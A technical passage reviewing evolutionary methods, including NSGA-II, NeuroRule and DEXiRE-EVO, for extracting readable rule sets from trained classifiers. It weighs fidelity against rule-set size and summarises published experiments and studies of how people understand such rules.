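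The k-th rule adds 1/(4k² − 1) to fidelity, so the gain falls from 0.333 for the first rule to 0.016 for the fourth. A rule is worth including as long as its gain exceeds the penalty per rule. The best rule set therefore has one rule at a penalty of 0.1, two at 0.05 and three at 0.02. Reaching 99% fidelity takes 25 rules with 50 conditions.

The trade-off depends on the kind of rule as well as on the classifier. A single oblique rule still matches this classifier exactly.

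### Putting both aims into one search

The cost per rule in the table is a weighted sum, the simplest way to combine the aims:

fitness = fidelity − λ × (number of rules).

Any evolutionary algorithm that optimizes a single score can use fidelity minus λ times the number of rules. The weight λ sets how much fidelity a further rule must add to improve the score, so at λ = 0.02 it must add more than two percentage points. Users seldom know in advance which λ they want, and they may have to run the search several times to find out.

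A weighted sum can also miss good compromises, however the user sets the weight. Suppose a search has found three rule sets for the running example:

- the best single rule, with two conditions and a fidelity of 0.833
- the list that crossover produced in the first section, with four conditions and 0.870
- the best set of three rules, with six conditions and 0.929

If each condition carries a fixed penalty, the list with four conditions scores higher than the single rule only when the penalty is below 0.018, and higher than the set of three rules only when it is above 0.029. No penalty satisfies both, so the list never scores highest. It is still the best of the three for someone who can accept at most five conditions.

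A size limit handles that case directly. The user sets a maximum number of rules or conditions, and the search maximises fidelity within it, as Matt and colleagues do with their budgets. A limit is easier to choose than a weight, because people can judge how many rules they are willing to read. However, crossover and mutation often produced rule sets that exceeded the limit in their experiments. The user can instead set a minimum fidelity and search for the smallest rule set that reaches it.

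Another option is to rank fidelity first and use size only to break ties. This would remove the two unnecessary rules from EMA's iris list, since deleting them changes no prediction. But a strict ranking allows any number of extra rules for the smallest gain in fidelity. In the running example, it would always rank 25 rules above 24.

Treating nearly equal fidelities as ties lets size decide between them, but it can make the ranking circular. For example, suppose rule sets with one, two and three rules have fidelities of 0.900, 0.908 and 0.916, and differences of up to 0.01 count as ties. The one-rule set beats the two-rule set on size, and the two-rule set beats the three-rule set on size, but the three-rule set beats the one-rule set on fidelity. Comparing every candidate with the best fidelity found so far avoids this circularity.

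### Keeping a Pareto front with NSGA-II

A Pareto search lets the user see the available rule sets before choosing a trade-off between fidelity and comprehensibility. One rule set dominates another if it is at least as good on both aims and better on at least one. The search returns the Pareto front, which consists of all the rule sets that no other candidate dominates. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, cite a rule learner by Minnaert and colleagues that can optimise several criteria. Its designers evaluated it by the Pareto front between accuracy and the number of rules. The learner performs rule induction, not rule extraction, but a front between fidelity and size works in the same way.

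NSGA-II (non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm II) is a widely used evolutionary algorithm for such problems. In each generation it pools parents and children, for example 100 of each, and keeps the best 100. To see how it chooses, suppose the pool contains the five rule sets below and the next generation has room for three.

| | Rule set | Conditions | Fidelity | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
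| A | IF x2 > 0.5 THEN class 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 1 | infinite |
| B | Best single rule with two conditions | 2 | 0.833 | 1 | 1.44 |
| C | Decision list from the first section | 3 | 0.810 | 2 | |
| D | Best pair of rules | 4 | 0.900 | 1 | 1.33 |
| E | Best set of three rules | 6 | 0.929 | 1 | infinite |

The algorithm starts with non-dominated sorting. B dominates C because it has fewer conditions and higher fidelity. No candidate dominates A, B, D or E, so these four form front 1. The algorithm sets them aside and repeats the test on the rest, which puts C in front 2. In a larger pool, it would continue with further fronts.

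NSGA-II fills the next generation one front at a time. Front 1 has four members for three places, so the algorithm chooses among them by crowding distance, which measures how far apart a candidate's neighbours on the front are. The two ends of the front, A and E, get an infinite distance and always stay. B's neighbours, A and D, differ by three conditions out of a range of five and by 0.150 in fidelity out of a range of 0.179, so B's distance is 0.60 + 0.84 = 1.44. D's neighbours are B and E, and its distance is 0.80 + 0.53 = 1.33. B's distance is larger, so A, B and E survive.

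The algorithm also uses these two criteria to select parents. In a tournament, the candidate from the lower-numbered front wins, and crowding distance decides between members of the same front. This spreads the search over the whole range of sizes. Some of that effort is wasted because no rule set is smaller than the empty one, which therefore always belongs to the first front. A user can exclude such cases by requiring a minimum fidelity.

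Threshold tuning suits a Pareto search because moving a threshold doesn't change the rule set's size. Any gain in fidelity therefore makes the new version dominate the old one, and the local search can keep it. Deleting a condition makes the rule set smaller but usually lowers fidelity, in which case neither version dominates the other. A memetic algorithm that tries such deletions needs another way to decide which version to keep, such as a temporary weighting of fidelity against size for each candidate.

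### Choosing one rule set from the front

A practical method is to choose the smallest rule set whose fidelity is within a fixed tolerance of the best. Lumadjeng and colleagues shorten equations in a similar way, keeping the fewest features that bring the validation score within 0.01 of the full equation's. If the front in the running example ends at four rules, a tolerance of 0.02 selects three rules and a tolerance of 0.05 selects two.

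Another method is to look for a bend in the front, beyond which further rules add little fidelity. In the running example, the second, third and fourth rules add 0.067, 0.029 and 0.016. The gains fall steadily after the first rule, so where the bend appears depends mostly on the graph's scale. The choice would be easier if the gains dropped suddenly at some point.

Whichever method the user prefers, it is best to measure the candidates again on fresh inputs first. The search picked each of them from thousands of rule sets, so their recorded fidelity is probably too high. Even on fresh inputs, small differences mean little, because a fidelity of 0.93 measured on 1,000 random inputs has a standard error of about 0.008.

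### Full fidelity from the network's weights

Lal and Mithal's NN2Rules derives rules from the network's weights instead of searching for them. It relies on the common ReLU unit, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The network is therefore linear within any region of inputs where the same units are active, and NN2Rules describes these regions with rules.

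Lal and Mithal illustrate this with a network that predicts whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). It has two hidden units. Working through the weights shows that both output 1 for red tomatoes of medium or big size and 0 for all others. The output unit computes sigmoid(n1 + n2 − 1), where n1 and n2 are the outputs of the hidden units. It exceeds 0.5 only when both are 1. This gives two rules, with "not ripe" as the default:

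- IF colour = red AND size = medium THEN ripe
- IF colour = red AND size = big THEN ripe

They match the network on all six possible tomatoes.

In larger networks, the method first finds rules for which feature values activate each unit in the first layer, then combines these rules layer by layer. If p units have n rules each, there are nᵖ possible combinations. Lal and Mithal reduce the work by making every rule list the features in the same order, so that two rules are compatible only if one is the beginning of the other. However, the fixed order splits some rules into several longer ones. The method also needs features with only a few distinct values, so Lal and Mithal divided each numerical feature into three ranges before training the network.

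The NN2Rules paper tests its method on networks with hidden layers of six and three units. The table compares each complete rule list, which always agrees with the network, with a shorter one that leaves out every rule that applied to no training example. The last column gives the shorter list's fidelity on the test inputs that the network misclassified.

| Data set | Rules in the complete list | Rules in the shorter list | Fidelity of the shorter list | Its fidelity on the network's errors |
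|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraceptive use | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admissions | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The number of dropped rules is a poor predictor of how much fidelity is lost. The income list lost most of its rules but hardly any fidelity, whereas dropping 19 of 182 rules on the car data reduced fidelity by 5.5 percentage points. This is probably because the car data contain every possible combination of feature values exactly once. Every test car is therefore a combination absent from the training data, and the dropped rules are needed for some of these cars. The nursery data have the same structure. On both data sets, the shorter list matched only about half of the network's errors, although there were few errors to match.

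Full fidelity did not produce a readable explanation. The income network has only nine hidden units, but its complete rule list is seven times as long as a list with one rule for each distinct combination of features among the high earners in the training data. Even the shortest list in the table has 134 rules. On the car data, the simplified TREPAN tree reached 95.1% fidelity, slightly higher than the shorter list, without using the network's weights.

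### Whether small rule sets are easier to understand

All of these methods treat size as a substitute for comprehensibility. Experiments with people support this only in part.

In August 2026, Lumadjeng and colleagues reported a survey of 36 people about simplified models. They took an equation that predicts loan default from 42 features, reduced it to seven features, and rewrote it in three simpler forms. A directional rule lists the features whose high or low values indicate default. A scorecard gives points for each condition an applicant meets, and a tally counts the conditions met. The respondents also saw the same forms of a fraud model.

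The respondents rated all three forms as easier to understand than the shortened equation. When asked how a given condition affects the prediction, they answered correctly 92% to 100% of the time for every form, including the equation. The 14 respondents from finance or risk management preferred the directional rule in 57% of cases, while the 20 AI researchers preferred the scorecard or tally in 72%. On the loan data, the scorecard and tally were much less faithful than the directional rule. Their rank correlation with the full equation was about 0.2, compared with 0.57 for the directional rule, where 1 means an identical ranking of applicants.

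The survey was small and recorded what people said they would use. It started from a readable equation rather than an opaque classifier. The directional rule may also seem easier than it is, because it gives no thresholds for "high" and "low", so a reader cannot classify a borderline applicant by hand.

A larger experiment comes closer to rule extraction. For *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained neural networks to judge wine and mushrooms from six features. They explained each network to 340 online participants with a decision tree, a linear surrogate or a mixture of both. Each participant predicted the network's answer for 40 cases, then tried to reverse its answer in 40 more by changing one feature. The surrogates agreed with the networks on 90% of the cases.

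With the tree in view, participants correctly predicted the network's answer in 78.7% of mushroom cases and 74.8% of wine cases. Following the tree without error would have scored 90%. When the tree was hidden, accuracy fell to 63.9% on both, compared with 50% for guessing. Hiding the linear surrogate's weights made no significant difference, so the weights were easier to remember. On wine, participants managed to reverse the network's answer in 43.6% of cases using the weights and 26.8% using the tree.

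Performance did not differ significantly between trees with two levels of splits and trees with three. This is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because both kinds of tree are small, with at most four and eight leaves respectively. The results probably overstate how well the public would do, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 other people who failed a short comprehension test.

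Earlier research found that format matters as well as size. According to *Visualizing Rule Sets*, Lakkaraju and colleagues found that people interpret unordered rule sets more accurately and efficiently than rule lists. A reader of a list has to remember that each rule applies only if no earlier one does, and EMA's output has the same disadvantage. The evidence on layout is mixed. *Visualizing Rule Sets* also cites a study in which structured text worked better than trees or tables for finding the conditions that match a case, but in a credit-scoring study by Huysmans and colleagues, people did best with tables.

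For *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote rule sets by hand for recommending food and medicine to aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. They varied the number and length of the rules, how often conditions were repeated, and whether the rules used newly defined concepts. New concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did, in both domains and in all the tasks. Counting conditions does not capture this difference. Size also had an effect in pilot studies for the closely related *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), where the number of lines affected how long people took to answer.

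Fürnkranz and colleagues showed crowdworkers 158 pairs of rules about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, films and mushrooms, and asked which rule in each pair was more plausible. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases. Across the whole series of experiments, 390 people gave 2,958 judgments. The participants showed no general preference for shorter rules and a weak preference for longer ones in two of the four domains.

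In the mushroom data, the rule IF odour = foul THEN poisonous covers 2,160 mushrooms, all of them poisonous. Another rule has five conditions on the mushroom's veil, gills, bruising, ring and stalk, and covers 2,192, also all poisonous. The shorter rule is quicker to apply, but the longer one describes more of the mushroom's features and may therefore seem more convincing.

These rules came from labelled data. In rules meant to explain a classifier, the additional conditions would be risky, because people might find them convincing even if the classifier ignored those features. Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish plausibility from comprehensibility, which they define by how accurately people apply a model to new cases. They cite two studies, including the one by Huysmans and colleagues, that found larger models harder to understand in this sense. Keeping rule sets small is therefore reasonable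 when people must apply the rules themselves, but the difference between six conditions and eight may not matter.

### Explaining the model or the world

The designer of a search must also decide whether the rules should match the network's answers or the correct ones. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argues that high fidelity and high accuracy are sometimes incompatible. They conflict when the network misclassifies an input, because a rule can't match both the network's answer and the correct one. In Zhou's own earlier work, one extraction algorithm produced either high fidelity with moderate accuracy or the reverse, depending on its settings.

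He solves this by separating two goals. In rule extraction *using* neural networks, people want an accurate and readable model of the world, and the network is only a tool for finding it, so they should ignore fidelity. In rule extraction *for* neural networks, people want to understand a particular network, so they should ignore accuracy. Rules that are more accurate than the network are undesirable in this case because they do not show how it works. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* extends the distinction to opaque models in general.

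For example, the shorter rule list for contraceptive use was 65.4% accurate on the test data, while the network was 64.7% accurate. Someone predicting contraceptive use would prefer the list. But for someone auditing the network, the 4.1% of cases where the two disagree are errors in the explanation, even when the list's prediction is correct.

With two classes, fidelity limits how far the accuracy of the rules can differ from that of the classifier, so the choice between fidelity and accuracy as the goal hardly matters at 99% fidelity. It matters more for short rule sets with 80% or 90% fidelity, the ones people are most likely to read.

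When there are only two classes, a fitness function that gives fidelity and accuracy equal weight does not reward rules for explaining the classifier's errors. Wherever the classifier is wrong, the rules must match either its prediction or the true class, and both earn the same score, so the errors have no influence on which rule set wins.

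## Experiments with evolved rules on trained classifiers

Since the early 2000s, several groups have evolved rules to match the predictions of a trained model. Their algorithms either tune thresholds through mutation or leave them fixed. None of the published descriptions includes a separate local search, so the experiments measure what evolution achieves on its own. A weakness of many of these experiments is that the search maximises fidelity but the published tables give accuracy.

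### REX

*Extraction of Fuzzy Rules from Trained Neural Network Using Evolutionary Algorithm* (Markowska-Kaczmar and Trelak, 2003) presents REX, which evolves fuzzy rules that imitate a neural network. Each candidate contains up to 20 rules and the fuzzy sets they use. Each fuzzy set is a triangle that peaks at its centre and falls to zero at the centres of the neighbouring sets, so REX only has to store the centre.

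For the iris data, REX found three sets for petal length, called short, medium and long here, with centres at 2.5, 2.6 and 6.8 cm. One rule assigns short petals to setosa and another assigns long petals to virginica. The third assigns medium petals to versicolor if they also meet a condition on width. Each flower gets the class of the rule that holds to the highest degree, and a rule with two conditions holds to the lower of their degrees. A petal of 4.5 cm is medium to a degree of 0.55 and long to a degree of 0.45. The flower is classified as versicolor if its width meets the other condition to a degree above 0.45, and as virginica otherwise.

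The fitness function rewards matches with the network and penalises mismatches, inputs that no rule covers, and the number of conditions and fuzzy sets. Mutation moves the centres of the fuzzy sets by random amounts, so evolution tunes the sets while searching for rules, without a separate local search. Markowska-Kaczmar and Trelak used a population of only 20 and averaged five runs.

| Data set | Features | Rules | Fidelity | Accuracy of the network |
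|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 3.8 | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| Wine | 13 | 4 | 91.0% | 99.4% |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 3 | 96.0% | 95.2% |

Three or four of REX's rules were enough for two of the networks but disagreed with the wine network on about 16 of 178 wines. On the same data, a method that learns fuzzy rules from labelled data reached 96.8% accuracy with 5.2 rules. Markowska-Kaczmar and Trelak point out that the two results are not fully comparable, because REX's measures fidelity to the network and the other measures accuracy. But the network misclassified only 0.6% of the wines, so REX's rules can be at most 91.6% accurate. Learning rules directly from the data would therefore have been better if the only goal was to classify wine.

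### G-REX

G-REX uses genetic programming, which evolves expressions built from operators, features and constants. Crossover swaps parts of two expressions. In *The Truth is in There*, Johansson, König and Niklasson (2004) applied it to car advertising, predicting four weeks ahead whether an unusually large share of interviewees would remember a brand. For each of four brands, they trained on 100 weeks and tested on 50. The fitness function rewarded fidelity and penalized length, and the algorithm had no local search.

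They extracted rules from two kinds of model. One averaged the outputs of eleven neural networks with five hidden units each, and the other was a set of boosted decision trees, in which each new tree is trained with a focus on the errors of the earlier ones. The table gives the average accuracy on the test weeks.

| | Brand that people name first | Brand that people name at all |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 82% | 84% |
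| Rules from the networks | 85% | 84% |
| Boosted trees | 67% | 77% |
| Rules from the boosted trees | 68% | 73% |
| Single tree learned from the data | 62% | 70% |

The same algorithm produced good rules from the good model and poor rules from the poor one, which suggests that it captured much of what each model had learned. However, Johansson and colleagues report no fidelity figures. They presume that the rules capture the general relationship in the networks because the rules and networks perform similarly, and they concede that fidelity was not a priority.

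Similar accuracy is weak evidence that the rules reproduce the networks' predictions. For Volvo, in the first column, the networks and the rules were both right in 92% of the 50 test weeks, so each made four errors. Fidelity was therefore between 84%, if the errors fell in eight different weeks, and 100%, if they fell in the same four. For Hyundai, the rules were right in 94% of the weeks and the networks in only 74%, so they disagreed in at least ten weeks and fidelity was at most 80%.

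The rules were short. One fuzzy rule for Ford predicts a good week if television spending is "rather high" and recent recall is "very high", where "very" squares the degree to which a condition holds.

In *Using Genetic Programming to Increase Rule Quality*, König, Johansson and Niklasson (2008) used G-REX for rule induction, changing only the target from a model's predictions to the true classes. Its accuracy averaged 81.1% on 13 data sets, compared with 80.2% for an ordinary decision tree, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also tried a new measure of comprehensibility called brevity, the average number of tests needed to classify an input. Including brevity in the fitness function cut the average from 5.0 tests to 1.9 and lowered accuracy by one percentage point, which was also not a significant difference. Brevity would suit rule extraction too, because a long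 rule set can still be quick to use if its first rules classify most inputs.

These runs had a population of 1,000 but a mutation probability of only 0.001, so most thresholds in the finished rules probably date from the random first generation. A local search would have had many thresholds to tune.

### Other combinations of evolution and trained models

Yedjour, Benyettou and Yedjour (2018), in *Symbolic interpretation of artificial neural networks using genetic algorithms*, evolved rules for networks with three to six hidden units. Their fitness function is a weighted sum of fidelity, "accuracy" and the number of rules. They count an input towards "accuracy" if at least one rule applies to it, so the measure is closer to coverage. The table shows how the weights changed the result for benign breast tumors.

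| Weight of fidelity | Weight of "accuracy" | Weight of few rules | Fidelity | "Accuracy" | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 100% | 94.7% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 97.8% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 96.3% | 98.2% | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 74.3% | 100% | 4 |

A search that ignored fidelity covered every tumor, but its agreement with the network fell by a quarter. The 100% fidelity in the first row is hard to interpret because the single rule left 5.3% of the inputs uncovered. The calculation must have omitted these inputs or counted them as the other class.

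In every round, the algorithm also deletes weak rules, which are those whose IF part and class together match less than 10% of the inputs, or those for which fewer than half of the covered inputs belong to the rule's class. This step is the closest any of these extraction algorithms comes to a local search, but it applies fixed limits without checking whether a deletion improves the rule set. The algorithm also cannot tune thresholds, because Yedjour and colleagues convert each feature to 0 or 1 at its average value before training. Nine such features allow only 19,683 possible IF parts, which a computer could list in full.

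Evans and colleagues evolved decision trees that imitate any classifier. According to *Evolutionary approaches to explainable machine learning* (2023), they used a modified NSGA-II to maximize agreement with the classifier and minimize the number of splits. The trees were about as accurate as four other kinds of extracted model and considerably simpler. The survey's description mentions no local search.

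*Applying Genetic Programming to Improve Interpretability in Machine Learning Models* (Ferreira, Guimarães and Silva, 2020) presents a method that explains one prediction at a time. It generates random points around an input and uses genetic programming to fit a local model to the classifier's predictions at those points. Evolution produces the explanation here, whereas Guidotti and colleagues use it in LORE to produce the neighbouring inputs. Ferreira and colleagues tested their method with random forests, deep networks and support vector machines on 20 data sets, and report more accurate explanations than those from existing methods.

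### How NeuroRule searches

NeuroRule (Kodavanti et al., September 2026) extends the rule-induction system from *EVOTER* (2022), which presents it as a way to replace opaque models with rule sets evolved on labelled data. NeuroRule keeps the form of the rules and most of the search method, but scores candidates by their agreement with a trained network.

A condition compares a feature with a threshold or with another feature, and may multiply a feature by a coefficient or raise it to a power. The comparison x1 > 0.5 · x2² therefore counts as one condition, although it is harder to read than x1 > 0.5. The conditions Kodavanti and colleagues describe cannot add features, so they cannot express the exact rule for the running example, x1 + x2 > 1.

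The algorithm chooses at random among three kinds of crossover. The first cuts both parents' lists and joins the top of one to the bottom of the other. The second draws rules at random from both parents. The third merges rules that predict the same class. Mutation can change a threshold, operator or coefficient. It can also add or remove conditions or whole rules, and reorder the rules. The program discards a mutation that creates a contradiction, such as "age below 20 and above 30", or a redundancy, such as "age below 20 and below 15". NeuroRule has no separate local search.

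Kodavanti and colleagues ran the search with 100 rule sets for 200 generations, or about 20,000 scored candidates. They used medical data on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. For each data set, they trained the network on patients whose values lay in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the distribution and tested extrapolation on those with more extreme values. They averaged all results over ten runs.

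### Far fewer conditions at the same accuracy

In one experiment, the search maximised only agreement with the network. In another, it used NSGA-II to minimise the number of conditions as well. The table compares the two experiments at the 90% split, with the figure from the first experiment listed first in each cell.

| | Conditions | Accuracy on typical patients | Accuracy on patients with extreme values |
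|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 73.3 → 1.9 | 93.8% → 96.1% | 93.8% → 93.7% |
| Heart disease | 75.0 → 6.5 | 87.6% → 86.8% | 84.4% → 83.1% |
| Diabetes | 101.2 → 13.9 | 71.2% → 71.6% | 70.6% → 70.7% |

The second objective made the rule sets between 7 and 39 times smaller across all nine combinations of data set and split. Kodavanti and colleagues say the smaller rule sets were often more accurate, but in their tables, accuracy on typical patients rose in four combinations, fell in four and stayed the same in one. A safer conclusion is that most conditions in the rules were unnecessary.

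For each run, Kodavanti and colleagues report the rule set that was most accurate on typical patients. If they chose it using the test patients, the figures in the middle column are slightly too high. They also state that NeuroRule's condition counts are consistently lower than EVOTER's, but this holds in only 11 of 18 comparisons.

### Accuracy where fidelity was needed

NeuroRule's fitness function measures fidelity, meaning agreement with the network, but the paper has no table of fidelity. The figures in its results tables must be accuracy on the true classes, because the network itself scores between 69% and 100% in them and would score 100% everywhere on fidelity.

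With two classes, the accuracy figures at least set limits on fidelity. The network and the rules disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong. If their error rates are eₙ and eᵣ, then

1 − (eₙ + eᵣ) ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |eₙ − eᵣ|.

Fidelity is lowest if the rules and the classifier never err on the same patient, and highest if their errors overlap as much as possible. The table gives these two limits for some of the results obtained without the size objective.

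| Patients | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the rules | Lowest possible fidelity | Highest possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, middle 80% | 100.0% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Breast cancer, the rest | 75.9% | 90.9% | 66.8% | 85.0% |
| Heart disease, middle 90% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 75.6% | 99.6% |
| Diabetes, middle 95% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 44.7% | 99.5% |

On the diabetes data, the rules are almost exactly as accurate as the network. With these accuracies, the two could still disagree on more than half of the patients, though this is unlikely because both models learned from the same data.

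Fidelity is known exactly only for the first row, where the network made no errors. It was still 94.7% when the size objective cut the average rule set from 38.6 conditions to 1.5. But EVOTER's rules, evolved on the true classes, agreed with the network on 94.4% of these patients, and on 95.3% with the size objective. This case therefore cannot show that imitating the network explains it better.

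NeuroRule learns from the network, and EVOTER learns from the data. Averaged over the nine combinations and without the size objective, NeuroRule was 0.6 percentage points more accurate than EVOTER on typical patients and 1.5 points more accurate on those with extreme values. Kodavanti and colleagues attribute this to the network smoothing out noise in the labels. With the size objective, NeuroRule was only 0.1 points more accurate on typical patients, and EVOTER was 0.2 points more accurate on those with extreme values, perhaps because short rules are already too simple to fit much noise.

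### Patients unlike the training data

In seven of the nine combinations, the rules were more accurate than the network on patients with extreme values. Kodavanti and colleagues think this suggests that the rules capture principles behind the data and extrapolate better. That helps with diagnosis but makes the rules a poorer explanation of the network.

In the second row of the table above, the network was wrong on 24.1% of these patients and the rules on only 9.1%. Even if the network also made every error the rules made, the rules would fail to reproduce about 62% of the network's errors. A hospital that wanted to know why the network fails on unusual tumors therefore could not use the rules to explain most of those failures.

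Publishing the rules' fidelity would have settled the question, and the search already computes it. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), which studies rules for a classifier of points in a network graph, reports the classifier's accuracy and the rules' fidelity separately. On one artificial data set, its method used six rules to match the classifier perfectly, and a competing method used four. The paper's published description doesn't mention evolutionary search.

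### Rules evolved without the original data

In their third experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues replaced the original data with random inputs labelled by the network and evolved rules on them without a size objective. Accuracy on real patients fell by an average of 3.8 percentage points for typical patients and 2.3 points for those with extreme values. The largest loss was 7.5 points, on typical breast cancer patients at the 95% split, and the smallest losses were on the diabetes data.

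Kodavanti and colleagues attribute the loss in accuracy to the rules reproducing the network's poor answers in regions where it had little training data. If so, part of the loss comes from copying the network more completely. The rules might even be more faithful than before over the whole range of possible inputs, but less useful for real patients. For the middle 80% of breast cancer patients, where fidelity can be calculated from the accuracy figures, it fell from 94.7% to 92.7%.

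The experiment generated only as many inputs as the original data set contained. For breast cancer, this means 569 random points in a 30-dimensional space, which leaves most of the space empty. The network could have labelled a hundred times as many with little computation, so the results probably understate what this approach can achieve.

### DEXiRE-EVO and corporate default

The largest experiment concerns loans to small firms. In *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models*, Fabbretti, Pasquino and colleagues (2026) used records of 50,718 Italian firms from 2015 to 2024, of which 6,695 defaulted. Each record covers one firm in one year, and only 1.4% of the records are followed by a default the next year. They trained several models and chose to explain the best one, an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Its balanced accuracy, the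 average of its accuracy on defaulting firms and its accuracy on surviving firms, was 0.901. Logistic regression, the traditional method, reached 0.551.

The DEXiRE-EVO algorithm uses NSGA-II to evolve 120 rule sets for up to 500 generations. It optimizes balanced fidelity and agreement with CIU (Contextual Importance and Utility), but not rule-set size. CIU estimates how much each feature matters for a given prediction and how it contributes to the outcome. A rule set scores well on agreement if it uses the features that are important according to CIU.

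Crossover exchanges parts of rule lists or parts of rules, and mutation changes thresholds, operators, features, conditions or whole rules. The algorithm has no separate local search. Every rule predicts default, and firms that match no rule are classified as surviving, so the order of the rules does not affect the predictions, even though Fabbretti and colleagues call the result an ordered decision list.

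The experiments compared DEXiRE-EVO with DEXiRE, an older method for neural networks. DEXiRE converts the activity of hidden units into yes-or-no values and derives rules from those. An XGBoost model has no hidden units, so the version in this comparison learns rules from the model's inputs and predictions.

| | Balanced fidelity | Agreement with CIU |
|---|---|---|
| DEXiRE | 0.832 | 0.444 |
| DEXiRE-EVO, all basic features | 0.854 | 0.697 |
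| DEXiRE-EVO, without data on the wider economy | 0.859 | 0.764 |
| DEXiRE-EVO, with each firm's past trends added | 0.854 | 0.591 |
| DEXiRE-EVO, average | 0.856 | 0.684 |

DEXiRE-EVO's gain in fidelity is modest, at 2.4 percentage points, but much larger than the variation in its results. The gain in agreement with CIU is much larger, but only DEXiRE-EVO optimised for this agreement, so the comparison mainly confirms that the search worked on its own objective. A run that optimised fidelity alone would have been more informative, because it would have shown how much fidelity was lost by also optimising for agreement with CIU.

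One of the extracted rule sets, for the model with all basic features, has a balanced fidelity of 0.853:

- IF retained earnings / total assets < −0.08 AND 9 ≤ age < 41 THEN default
- IF cash flow / total assets ≤ 0.02 AND age ≥ 9 THEN default
- Otherwise no default

For a 15-year-old firm with assets of €1 million, the first rule predicts default if retained earnings, the profits and losses accumulated over the years, are below −€80,000. The second predicts default if yearly cash flow is €20,000 or less. Once the firm is 41, the prediction depends only on its cash flow.

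These rules never classify a firm younger than nine years as at risk. Fabbretti and colleagues find this sensible, because odd financial ratios are common in young firms and become a warning sign only later. But if the XGBoost model predicts default for a five-year-old firm, the rules can't explain why. The upper age limit of 41 also comes without an economic reason and may be an accident of the search. Deleting the limit and measuring fidelity again would show whether it matters, and a memetic algorithm could do this automatically.

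A balanced fidelity of 0.853 may also be less impressive in practice than it sounds. Suppose the model flags 1,000 of 10,000 firms and the rules agree with it on 85.3% of each group. The rules would flag 853 of the firms that the model flags, but also 1,323 that it does not. The model would therefore classify as safe about six in ten of the firms that the rules flag.

Fabbretti and colleagues print five of 21 extracted rule sets, chosen partly because they use the most informative features. All five have a balanced fidelity between 0.850 and 0.867, but they use different features. One includes a firm's size and the default rate in its sector, and another includes a firm's sales relative to its assets. Some of these differences reflect the different models. But even the two rule sets for the same model with all basic features differ, since only the second uses the sector. Their fidelity is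 almost the same, at 0.853 and 0.852, so a bank would need more than fidelity to decide which one to use.

### No direct test of memetic extraction

No published experiment appears to use a memetic algorithm to extract rules from a trained classifier. Despite its title, *A new memetic approach for the classification rules extraction problem* by Benkhider and Drias does not seem to do so either, since its abstract mentions no trained classifier. The direct evidence for evolutionary extraction thus comes from algorithms without local search, and the evidence for adding local search comes from rule induction.

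Local search without evolution has been used in a related task. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) combines a rule set with an opaque classifier to make joint predictions. The search keeps a single candidate and adds or removes one rule at a time, alternating between improving accuracy, interpretability and transparency. It sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a local optimum. The method uses the classifier's predictions, but it is designed to produce a good joint predictor, not to explain the classifier.

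Adding threshold tuning to NeuroRule would take little compute, at least for its shortest rule sets. With 569 patients, a threshold can fall in at most 568 gaps between neighbouring values. Trying every gap for each threshold in a two-condition rule would take about 1,100 scores, compared with 20,000 for the whole evolutionary run. For rule sets with 70 conditions, tuning every threshold once would take about 40,000 scores, so the compute needed would depend on whether the algorithm shrinks a rule set before tuning it.

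### How far the tested models are from those in wide use

For tabular data, the classifiers in these experiments are close to those used in practice. XGBoost and random forests are common in credit scoring, and DEXiRE-EVO explained a model of this kind on hundreds of thousands of real records. The neural networks in these experiments are much further from current practice. Those of Yedjour and colleagues had three to six hidden units, and the largest whose size is known, NeuroRule's, had 48. With 30 input features, NeuroRule's network has 1,504 weights. A language model with a billion weights, which is small by current standards, has about 660,000 times as many.

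These methods only use a model's answers, so the inputs are a bigger obstacle than the number of weights. A rule about age or cash flow makes sense because the feature does. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a condition such as "the red value of pixel 20,417 exceeds 0.3" explains nothing even if it is correct. There are also far more combinations to search, since ten features can form 120 different triples, whereas the numbers in this image can form more than 500 trillion.

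Other researchers have extracted rules from image classifiers with greedy methods, but no evolutionary study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested rule sets on image, text or language models. Kodavanti and colleagues list image and sequence networks as future work. They also suggest that explaining embeddings, the lists of numbers with which many models represent their inputs, could be a step towards understanding language models. Like the evolutionary studies, the non-evolutionary method *CFIRE* (2025) targets models trained on tabular data. It builds global rules from many local explanations.

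Rules are also harder to extract from a language model, because it produces text instead of choosing from a short list of classes. A rule search could still address a narrow question, such as whether the model refuses a request. Someone would first have to describe each request with readable features, such as its topic or length, and the rules could only be as good as those descriptions.

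## How rules differ from gradient-based explanations

To explain an image or language model, people usually score each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, by its effect on the output. They rarely look for rules. For a neural network, the scores that take the least computation come from the gradient, which consists of the derivatives of the output with respect to each input feature. These scores give different information from a rule, even when both explain the same prediction.

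### The gradient at one input

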